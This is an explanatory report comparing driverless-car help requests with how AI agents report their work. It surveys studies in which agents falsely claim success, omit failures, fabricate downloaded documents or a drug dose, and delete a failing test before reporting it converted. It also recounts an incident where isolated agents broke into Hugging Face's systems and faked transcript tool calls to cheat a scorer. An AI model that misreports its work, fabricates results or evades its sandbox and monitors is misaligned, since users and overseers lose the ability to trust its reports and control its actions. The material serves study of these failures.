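Each of these requests was reasonable, since a cautious car should probably check before crossing a busy junction without working lights. On a normal day, a small staff can support a large fleet because cars need help at different times and for different reasons. During the power cut, however, hundreds of cars needed help for the same reason on the same evening. Someone who knew about the outage could have given them all much of the information they needed in one message, but the system had assistants confirm one intersection at a time.

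Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having no power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. Humans therefore confirm fewer decisions during a blackout. This is probably a good trade if the cars recognize dark signals as reliably as Waymo reports, because waiting for confirmation created a hazard.

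However, both fixes are designed for power cuts. An earthquake or a sudden flood could cause the whole fleet to send a different kind of request at once, and the alert for dark signals might not catch it.

The overload was easy to notice because everyone nearby could see the cars stopped at dark intersections, and Waymo suspended service within an hour of the surge. In Austin, by contrast, more than five weeks passed between the first known school-bus case and the decision to correct the software.

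### A wrong answer in Austin

On January 12, 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what happened next in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate.

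Three other vehicles drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car then sent Waymo's staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went past. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The car behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

The request system worked until the human gave that answer, which led the car to break the law after a correct stop. The car had stopped where the law required, identified the right uncertainty and asked someone who could see its camera feeds. Without the exchange, it might well have waited until the bus pulled in its arms, and the delay would have mattered little because the car was empty.

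The companies gave Senator Markey assurances about unsafe advice in the weeks after this incident. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey quotes Zoox as writing that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo gave a weaker assurance, that its software can reject suggestions when it determines that doing so is appropriate, which means it could still accept a bad one.

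The software understandably accepted this answer, because the car had been unable to tell whether the signals were on and the assistant said they were off. With the lane also clear, driving on would have looked legal and safe, and checking for obstacles could not expose the error.

A better safeguard would account for the consequences of a wrong answer. A wrong "no" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, when a wrong "yes" would have delayed it by about a minute. Waymo could require a second person to confirm any answer that releases a car from a stop for a school bus. Two people looking at the same poor image might make the same mistake. The check would also take more staff time, but the question probably comes up rarely enough to make that manageable.

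The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driver's license, because half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need only a local one. It also asked whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. This assistant was in Michigan, so concerns about overseas staff probably do not apply. A delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the answer, because the bus was standing still with its signals on. The assistant may have misread the video, perhaps because several other drivers were treating the bus as safe to pass.

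### What Cruise told its regulators

After the October 2023 crash, information was lost at a later point, between Cruise and its regulators. The taxi's cameras had recorded the woman being dragged, and many people at the company knew by the next day, when it began briefing officials.

Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what its staff had disclosed. The firm found that staff had played the video, or tried to, in meetings with regulators, but had not told them that the car had moved again with the woman underneath. Staff had intended the video to show this, but a poor internet connection interfered with the playback in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgment, and did not conclude that the employees had set out to deceive the regulators.

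Cruise's early crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and a bad connection cannot explain an omission from a written report. California suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Separately that year, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a $500,000 fine.

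The car misclassified the collision as it happened, but its recordings were accurate, and Cruise's staff learned from them what the car had done. An official who relied on the company's first written report would not have known that the car moved again after it stopped.

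## How often AI agents report success they did not achieve

An AI agent that fails at a task usually still writes a final report, which researchers can compare with what the agent did, whereas a car that misreads a closed lane may drive on without sending any message. In the studies that have made this comparison, the rate of false success reports was about 80% in one, 45% in part of another and under 2% in a third. Much of the difference arises because the percentages are calculated from different totals.

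### Failed customer-service tasks

Advani collected 9,876 graded runs from tau2-bench, a public test in which AI agents handle requests from simulated customers, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A check of the database at the end of each run determines whether the agent succeeded. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, or about 18%.

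Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's closing message for typical phrases. "Successfully" or "all set" pointed to a false success, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human pointed to an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes (35.6% of failures), 753 honest failures (43.5%) and 361 ambiguous cases (20.9%).

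The automatic labels seem fairly reliable, even though matching phrases is a crude method. In a manual review of 200 failures, human labels agreed with the automatic ones in 91.5% of cases, but the review did not cover the ambiguous group. If every ambiguous case were a false success, the share of false successes would rise from 36% to 56%.

Tasks with several parts may also cause errors. If an agent cancels a reservation correctly but refunds the wrong amount, it could truthfully write that the reservation "has been cancelled", and the phrase search would still label the run a false success. The honest group may also be too large, because it includes agents that ended by asking "shall I proceed?" Those agents left the task unfinished without admitting that anything had gone wrong.

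The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by type of customer service. False successes made up 45% of the 393 airline failures and 47% of the 895 retail failures, but only 3% of the 442 telecom failures. In telecom, 79% of failures were honest. The simulated telecom customer can check the state of the system independently, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. But telecom was the only domain of this kind and had only 15 false successes, and Advani calls the explanation a hypothesis.

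Models differed just as much. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, roughly 30–35% for the two Anthropic models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. A model with a higher share of false successes can still mislead fewer customers than one with a lower share if it fails less often.

### The same pattern without the wording

Advani also used a second benchmark, AppWorld, where the labels don't depend on an agent's wording. Agents run errands in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. At the end, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database, and separate tests check whether it made the right changes in the apps. In 1,879 failed runs with an explicit verdict, the agents wrote "success" 1,425 times, or 75.8%.

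That figure needs more caution than the customer-service results. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are several generations behind the agents people use now. Advani also had to leave out much of the data. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, so their verdicts contained no information, and another 3,120 runs stopped without a verdict.

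Including the excluded designs that always wrote "success" would raise the share of false successes, while including the excluded failed runs that stopped without a verdict would lower it. The 75.8% therefore applies only to certain older agents when they failed and gave a verdict. It is good evidence that false success is not just a habit of polite customer-service language, but it shows little about how common false success is today.

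False successes made up 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that wrongly claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. Agents presumably fail less often on easy tasks, so there may be fewer false successes there in total, but a supervisor who checked only the difficult work would miss them.

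### Tasks that agents cannot complete

An agent that reports success after an ordinary failure may have had no sign of trouble. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this much less likely by obstructing the tasks. The title refers to employees who hide bad news from their superiors. The researchers counted a run as upward deception when the agent's final report implied success but the record of the run showed failure. This definition doesn't require the agent to have a motive.

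The researchers wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law, and gave them to agents built on 11 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some tasks, the tool for reading files returned an error. In others, the file opened but did not contain the answer, or the agent had no tool for downloading the document it needed. An honest agent could pass every test by reporting the problem.

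| Obstacle | Behavior counted | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reader is broken | Answers without reporting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| File lacks the answer | Answers without reporting the gap | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| File is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Uses the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| Download tool is missing | Does not report the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
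| Document does not exist online | Does not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

Some agents fabricated results as well as omitting failures. On average, in 45% of runs where the requested document did not exist, they wrote one and saved it as if they had downloaded it. They did so in 22% of runs where only the download tool was missing. Guo and colleagues excluded cases in which the agent gave any hint that the document was made up, so these percentages are conservative.

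In another case, an agent had to find a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto. Its log recorded that it had found no dose, but it gave the user a specific number with a plausible explanation. Someone who read only the answer would have had no reason to question it.

GPT-5 did much better when asked to download a document that did not exist, and it reported every failed download. It often wrote a substitute file but labeled it as synthetic, so the researchers counted no fabricated documents. They think OpenAI's work on reducing deception probably explains the result. However, GPT-5 still answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of the tasks with a broken file reader.

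All of these rates apply only to tasks that something has blocked. They don't measure how often an agent misleads its user in ordinary use, when most tools work and most files exist. Some of the tasks also required a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list, which left the agent little room to explain a problem.

### Unfinished work with nothing in the way

Smyth and colleagues studied a more ordinary situation, in which the task is long but the agent can complete it. Their OverclaimBench has five file-review tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code for security problems and turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief.

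The researchers gave twelve models 20 attempts at each task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. All the files for a task fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so agents did not leave files unread for lack of space. The instructions also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, which gave it an obvious place to mention any files it had skipped.

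The researchers used a lenient test, counting a file as "touched" if the agent saw at least one line that appeared in no other file, even if only in search results. Seeing just the filename did not count. By this standard, 774 runs, or 67.9%, still left at least one file untouched.

Agents read even less thoroughly, seeing every line in only 19.3% of runs. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. The researchers did not count partial reading against an agent when classifying its report, so a review could pass as complete even if the agent had barely looked at some files.

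For the 774 incomplete runs, a language model compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. It classified 152 reports as disclosing that the review was incomplete, 213 as not mentioning it, and 409 as explicitly claiming a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, which made up 80.4% of incomplete runs, "misleading".

Agents explicitly claimed completeness in 52.8% of incomplete runs. The 80.4% figure also includes reports that made no such claim, so it is not a rate of false statements. Reports without an explicit claim were about a third of the misleading ones, and a user who had asked for a full review would probably still assume the review was complete.

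The models rank differently depending on whether omissions count as misleading. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of misleading reports, at 59% of its incomplete runs, but all 36 of those reports contained an explicit false claim. Grok-4.6 made only eight such claims but left the gap out of 54 reports. Counting only explicit claims would have made Grok look like the most honest model, even though it disclosed its gaps less often than Opus 5. The three GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs, split almost equally between omissions and explicit claims.

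Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely than less capable ones to admit an incomplete review.

### What users miss

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each set of files to test whether agents skipped only irrelevant files, in which case a false claim of completeness would do little harm. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%.

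Agents missed defects largely because they had not read the relevant lines. When an agent had seen all the lines needed to identify a defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had not. The false claim gave the user a reason not to look again, though it did not cause the agent to miss anything.

Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more defects, at 76.8%. But the mathematical proof-checking task produced a larger share of these admissions, and its defects were generally harder to find. A user who reads that several files remain unchecked also knows that the review can't rule out problems in them.

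Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, using large collections with evidence spread across several files, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. The 1,140 runs cover only five tasks. For these reasons, the 67.9% does not estimate the share of all agent work that is incomplete.

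### When an agent supervises other agents

Many coding agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which work separately and report back. The main agent then has the same problem as a human supervisor, because it may know what a subagent did only from the subagent's report.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In both companies' model families, more reviews touched every file when the models had to delegate, although the improvement was not clear for GPT-5.6-terra.

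With delegation, the share of the remaining incomplete reviews that misled the user rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. Across the six models, 83% to 100% of incomplete delegated reviews did not disclose the gap.

Users may still have been better off with delegation. Since it reduced the number of incomplete reviews, the number of misleading reviews could have fallen even where a larger share of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The reviews that stayed incomplete may also have had the gaps that were hardest for the main agent to detect, for instance because a subagent skipped a file without mentioning it. Anthropic has acknowledged a related weakness in its system card for Opus 5, a document describing the model's tests and known risks. Smyth and colleagues quote the company as writing that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without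 verifying them".

### Ordinary coding sessions

The best figures on agents in real use come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the AI research organization Transluce. Benchmarks test agents on tasks that researchers picked, while this study covers sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of people's work with coding agents, and sessions from Transluce's own staff.

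Among other behaviors, Zhang measured "overselling success", in which an agent presents its work as more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. A language model scored each transcript against detailed instructions and classified any overselling as severe or not. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code directly into a live product.

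The model found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions, or about 86. In Transluce's own 3,627 sessions, the rate was 0.1%, or a handful of cases. In one session, an agent updating a set of software tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests, with a check mark next to the item.

The gap between the two collections is large and may reflect differences in users, tasks and models. Transluce builds tools for inspecting agents, so its staff may give clearer instructions or catch problems earlier. Zhang warns against using the data to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The same problem makes the gap hard to explain.

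The 1.8% figure probably underestimates overselling as a whole. It leaves out cases that were misleading but not severe, and Zhang tried to avoid false alarms in the severe category. The scoring also relied on transcripts, so it would miss a false success that began with a faulty tool's output.

Smyth and colleagues cite another study of real use, which examined 20,574 coding-agent sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting, in which an agent gives a false account of its own work, made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behavior the researchers found. The percentage is a share of those episodes, not of all sessions.

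### Comparing the percentages

The headline figures are about 80% of incomplete runs, 45% of failures and 1.8% of all sessions. They don't contradict each other because they are shares of different totals. The last column of the table converts each one to a share of everything the researchers examined.

| Study | What it counts | Reported figure | Share of all runs or sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
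| Smyth and colleagues | False claims and omissions | 80.4% of 774 incomplete runs | 54.6% of 1,140 |
| Advani, airline tasks | False successes | 45% of 393 failures | About 10% of 1,797 |
| Zhang, public sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 |

The conversion closes only part of the gap. The rest comes from differences in the tasks and in what each study counted. Smyth and colleagues chose long reviews that agents often leave unfinished, and they counted omissions. Advani's airline tasks were shorter, and agents completed 78% of them. Zhang studied whatever people happened to be doing and counted only severe cases. Nobody has yet applied one definition to all three kinds of work, so we can't say how much each factor contributes.

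A supervisor who reads only the agents' reports also needs to know what share of the tasks reported as successful actually failed. In Advani's airline and retail runs, agents succeeded 4,538 times and falsely claimed success about 600 times. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, a rough estimate is that 12% of the claims, or about one in nine, were false. The same calculation for telecom gives about one in 240.

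The result for OverclaimBench is much worse. Agents touched every file in 366 reviews, but in 622 they missed files and did not disclose it. So 63% of the reviews with no admission of missed files were incomplete. For this kind of work, a report without a warning is little evidence that the agent finished.

In Advani's runs, agents flagged 38% of their failures on airline tasks, 28% on retail tasks and 79% on telecom tasks, excluding ambiguous cases. In OverclaimBench, agents flagged 20% of their incomplete reviews. These figures do not show whether the agents failed to notice the other problems or noticed them and did not report them. Robotaxi companies have not published a comparable figure for their cars.

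### What the developers report

Most of the models in these studies are no longer the newest, and there is some evidence of improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes an automated audit in which Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

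The improvement did not extend to honesty in general. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when the developer requested this in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the harm seemed low. The company published the card on September 1, 2026, and has since released Claude Fable 5.2, so the results describe the previous version.

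Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, reports from Anthropic's June card that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. These results can both be correct, since summarizing code and reviewing a whole collection of files are different tasks, but they show that a low rate on a developer's own test does not guarantee a low rate on a long and tedious job. OverclaimBench did not include Sonnet 4.6, so Fable 5 may still have been a large improvement over it on that task.

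OpenAI has reported the problem in its own models too. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a newer model, and in a September 9 update OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

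The same update links one of those tests to an incident earlier in the year, in which agents that OpenAI had meant to run in isolation worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. Some expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried different ways of tampering with the transcripts. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of fake tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

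This is an extreme case, and the agents were not reporting to an ordinary user. But it shows a weakness in any measurement that assumes the transcript is accurate. If an agent can insert a record of reading a file it never opened, its false claim to have read the file will look true. An end-state check doesn't have this weakness as long as the agent can't also alter the database or file the check examines.

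## Why agents claim success, and when they ask or admit failure instead

A driverless car's software sends a question when it reaches a situation its developers prepared it to ask about. With an AI agent, the same model does the work and writes the report, which is ordinary text. This difference explains some false reports of success, but researchers have other explanations, including how developers train the models and the models' failure to notice mistakes.

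### The two reporting paths

The vehicle companies have named some of the triggers for a help request, such as an unusual road closure. They have not published how their software decides that a scene is ambiguous, so any account of how much it relies on fixed rules is partly a guess. But the developers did decide in advance that some situations should lead to a request.

The closest equivalent for an agent is a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. These prompts depend on the type of action, not on whether the work is going well. An agent has to ask before deleting a file even if the deletion is correct, but it can report that a feature works without asking.

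Even these prompts are becoming less common. Users approve 93% of them, and Anthropic built an "auto mode" in which classifiers, programs that sort actions by risk, do much of the checking instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces this default for the Pro, Max and Team plans.

An agent can stop at any time, much as a car can pull over. But the basic agent loop has no separate state for being stuck, so an agent that gives up ends with a message, just as a successful one does.

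A developer can add a clearer exit signal, but the model still has to use it truthfully. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes trying this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). His software let the agent finish only after it had written a set sentence saying, roughly, that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. A car's report that it has parked is easier to check, because staff can look through its cameras.

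Some driving errors also become apparent sooner than an agent's mistakes, which may have no visible effect until someone uses the work. Other driving errors have no physical effect, as when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

How soon that happens depends on how people use the agent. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted, so a person working alongside it could react quickly. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

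| Part of the path | Driverless car | AI agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Situations that developers chose in advance, plus the software's own uncertainty | Mostly the model's judgment, plus permission prompts in some products | Company statements; "mostly" is an inference |
| Message | A specific question with live video | Free text from the model that did the work | Company statements and published studies |
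| Fallback | Stop or pull over, if there is room | End the turn, with no standard signal for being stuck | Company statements for cars; an inference from the usual design for agents |
| Feedback | Quick for collisions and blockages, missing for some violations | Often none until someone tests or uses the work | Inference from individual cases |

None of this prevents an agent from reporting a failure. In one OverclaimBench run, Smyth and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to vet 240 mathematical proofs. It reported reading 74 of them line by line and named 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap in its review. In another run of the same task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported reading all 240 in full.

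### Training that rewards apparent success

Greenblatt attributes false success reports mainly to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing description of finished work, training rewards both.

Suppose a grader detects 30% of false claims of success and gives no credit for admitting failure. An agent that fails would then get full marks 70% of the time by claiming success. Training on enough tasks like this would favor false claims, even if nobody at the company wanted them.

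Greenblatt calls the resulting behavior "apparent-success-seeking". He based his account mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, along with other people's impressions. The models tended to skip parts of a task that were harder and that a program could not easily check. He guesses that training rewarded them for leaving out parts where failure would be obvious, and for not mentioning the omission.

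One of Greenblatt's examples is a request to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something. Opus 4.5 added new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. It acknowledged that it hadn't done the conversion only when he asked directly.

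These observations fit the training explanation, but only the developer can see which behavior the graders rewarded. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. They also cite experiments in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching improvement in correctness.

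This is particularly likely in coding, because graders may rely on an agent's summary of a long job. Yang and colleagues warn that evaluators who give credit for claimed success may reward the report instead of the work. ETH SRI, a research lab in Zurich, claims more broadly that training teaches agents to always find a way to "succeed" at whatever they are given.

Agents could also learn to report false success without bad grading. The training tasks may have been easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported. A model that had learned to finish tasks would then have behaved the same as one that had learned to say it had finished them, so grading would not have favored either. The difference would appear only later, on a longer or more tedious job. Smyth and colleagues suggest both this explanation and bad grading, but did not test either.

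Both versions predict more trouble on hard tasks, where doing the work takes more effort but claiming to have done it doesn't. In tests cited by Smyth and colleagues, METR did find more cheating on the hardest tasks. Advani found that false successes made up a larger share of failures on easy tasks than on hard ones. The two findings need not conflict, because Advani measured what agents said once they had failed, while METR measured how often they cheated. Advani's agents also used much older models.

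### Mistakes the agent does not notice

An agent may also report success because it does not know that anything is wrong. The best evidence for this comes from *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers. They used the development histories of 140 real software projects to build 280 chains of 20 requests, in which each request added to the code from earlier requests.

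Ten coding agents worked through the chains of requests. Each request began a new conversation, so the agent had the code from earlier requests but no memory of writing it. The agent could write and run its own tests, and it submitted the work once it judged the request complete. The researchers then ran hidden tests taken from the original developers and gave the agent the next request without telling it the result.

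On average, the agents finished 51% of chains with every hidden test passing. They tended to submit work when their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. An agent that misunderstands a request can easily write a test that contains the same misunderstanding.

Reviewing finished code did not help much either. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether an implementation was correct, without saying who had written it, the models were right 53% of the time. An agent that can't tell correct work from incorrect work has little basis for reporting honestly that it failed.

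Small rates of unnoticed failure also add up. If an agent gets each request right 95.4% of the time, it has only a 39% chance of getting a whole chain of 20 requests right (0.954^20). In about the same share of actual chains, the agents passed every request on the first try and never broke an earlier test. Once the code contained a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often as it would have on working code.

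Cuadron and Gupta also told agents that their work had failed, without saying how, and gave them one attempt to repair it. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes. They would probably have fixed more if they had known about the mistakes and kept quiet, which suggests that they hadn't known. The evidence is not conclusive, because an agent can know that something is broken without being able to repair it.

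These results have some limits as evidence about reporting, because the agents could submit work but had nobody to ask, and a submission that failed the hidden tests counted as a "silent miss" even if the agent had expressed doubts. Some of the mistakes may also have been reasonable readings of an unclear request. In a trial from the developers' own code, two models between them solved 78% of the requests. The researchers checked the rest for missing requirements and either rewrote them or kept them as hard but fair.

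In OverclaimBench's proof-checking task, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a proof with one faulty step. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the difference. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have reconstructed a familiar argument from memory instead of checking the one in the file.

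Bad training incentives may be part of the reason agents fail to notice their failures. Greenblatt found that agents seemed reluctant to test whether a whole program worked from start to finish, even when he asked them to, and preferred narrow tests that were likely to pass. He suspects, with less confidence than on other points, that failed tests had led to low scores in training. If so, the same incentive makes agents less likely both to detect failures and to report them.

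### Lost context and misleading tools

When a long job doesn't fit in an agent's context window, the software has to shorten or summarize the history, and a failed step may disappear from it. An agent that writes its report from the shortened history could leave out the failure without having ignored it.

Greenblatt did see more incomplete work late in long sessions. Opus 4.5 often declared itself finished just before running out of space. Opus 4.6, which could take in five times as much text (a million tokens, or pieces of words), tended to stop early after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Both models stopped while they still had room, so forgetting is not the obvious explanation. Greenblatt suggests that training may have rewarded finishing early, for example by penalizing long attempts or failing any that ran out of space.

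Lost context also can't explain most of the false claims in OverclaimBench. The largest set of files took up 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models, and the other four sets took up 27% or less. Sonnet 5, which opened only one of 240 proofs, had used hardly any of its context window. Smyth and colleagues could not rule out an effect of context limits on the four open-weight models, which anyone can download.

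Sometimes the false success comes from ordinary software. *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't* (Leth, 2026) describes a feature on Leth's website that notified search engines about changed pages and reported how many it had submitted. The feature counted attempts, even though the search service was rejecting every one. A control for clearing stored pages also reported success for page names that did not exist. Leth later found in his notes three features with this kind of fault from a single quarter.

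One developer's website is weak evidence of how common this is, but an agent that calls such a tool receives a confirmation and has no reason to doubt it. Some agent software has the same fault, such as the AppWorld designs that always recorded "success". Making the model more honest would not correct a status that the software records regardless of the outcome.

### What agents know when they report success

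To tell whether an agent failed to detect a problem or failed to report it, researchers need to know whether it had registered the failure when it wrote the report. The strongest single example of an agent leaving out a problem it had detected is in Zhang's study, where the agent deleted a test and reported it as converted. Just before writing the report, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but that most of the core functionality was intact. It then decided to write a summary and mark the task as complete.

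Greenblatt describes several cases that look similar. In one, he asked an agent to set up new machines with an existing script. The script produced error messages, but the agent reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt found that the machines did not work and asked about it, the agent immediately mentioned that the script had failed. More generally, he found that agents that had stopped early would usually admit it when he asked whether they had completed the full instructions.

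This is weaker evidence than the deleted test, because a question can cause an agent to look again. In another of Greenblatt's examples, agents built a set of test questions, some of which contained part of the answer. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neat sample without comment. When he asked whether there were any issues, it identified the problem at once. The agent may have noticed the flaw earlier, or it may have looked for flaws only when asked. Xu and colleagues' figure of 93.6% accuracy on direct questions is ambiguous in the same way.

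For part of their study, Yang and colleagues collected cases from real coding conversations in which an agent later admitted that its report had been wrong, and sorted them into four categories. The most common was overstated success. The others were misreported observations, evidence attributed to the wrong source, and faulty technical explanations. Resolving a case took 4.3 more user messages on average, and about 13 minutes of recorded response and running time. Because the method relied on admissions, it could not find errors that agents never admitted.

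OverclaimBench adds evidence that agents had the information they needed to report accurately. An agent's record of tool calls lists every file it opened, so the agent that claimed to have read all 240 proofs had a record showing that it hadn't. But scoring a report against that record cannot show whether the model considered the record when writing the report.

Some of the misleading reports contain no false statement. GPT-5.6-terra reviewed a payments service with 221 files and wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and a reader would probably assume it had read them all. A model that had learned to describe its work in the most favorable true terms would write the same sentence without any plan to mislead, so the careful wording alone does not show intent.

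There is little evidence of deliberate lying. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports on the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents work on shared tasks. Its staff ran 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each. They saw many self-serving falsehoods, but never saw an agent write in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then do so. This doesn't rule out deception, because an intention can influence a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning.

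The studies suggest that agents can often tell what they skipped, deleted or failed to run, but leave it out of the report. In terms of the earlier formula, this is mainly a reporting problem. Faulty work is mainly a detection problem, because agents are much worse at recognizing errors in work they completed. An agent can check the record to see whether it read a file, but a subtle bug looks the same as correct code.

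### Whether this amounts to misalignment

Greenblatt argues that current models are misaligned in an everyday sense, because they do not reliably try to do what their developers and users want. He writes that he would consider a human colleague pathologically dishonest if they oversold their work this often. He also says he almost never sees an agent volunteer that it may have done a poor job.

These problems probably don't extend to everything agents do. Greenblatt was using agents on difficult, loosely defined jobs, often for long periods without supervision, and he expects the problems to be much rarer when a person works closely with an agent on typical programming tasks. Consistent with that, Zhang found severe overselling in under 2% of ordinary sessions. Greenblatt does not think the models have a hidden goal or are sabotaging the work, and he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in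 a clearly intentional way. He also says that many of his examples are hard to classify as either misalignment or a lack of ability.

The BOBA results strengthen that last point. An agent that submits broken code because its tests passed has made a mistake, and calling it misalignment would suggest the wrong fix. The term is more reasonable for the deleted test and the failed setup script, where the agent had information that any user would have wanted.

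Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished much less often than Opus 4.5, though he also saw more blatant cheating, possibly because he had started giving it harder work. In April 2026 he estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for future models as his were for the ones he used. He expected similar behavior to persist on work whose quality even experts disagree about.

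### When agents ask

Agents stop to ask questions quite often. In about 500,000 sessions that Anthropic examined, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than human interruptions did.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but it warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the numbers. A count of questions also leaves out those the agent should have asked but didn't, and a count of a car's assistance requests has the same gap.

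In Anthropic's sample, about 59% of Claude's stops concerned what the user wanted or would allow: 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% to seek approval before an action. Another 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, and 12% were to request missing passwords or other access.

The requests for access most resemble a car's request at a blocked street, because the agent cannot continue without outside help. No category is specifically for reports that finished work had failed, but some may be among the remaining 8% or the stops for diagnostic information. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and Anthropic published only the common ones.

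Asking what a user wants is a different task from reporting a failure. If a request is vague, the agent can see the gap in the instructions before it starts, and it cannot look up what the user prefers. Asking also does not imply that the agent did anything wrong. To report a failure, the agent has to examine its own result and say that it fell short. Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, but it is not obvious that this training would carry over to admitting mistakes.

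An airline's agent could therefore ask a customer which card should receive a refund, then report a refund it never made. The question shows that the agent noticed an ambiguity in the request, but not that it would notice or mention a failed payment.

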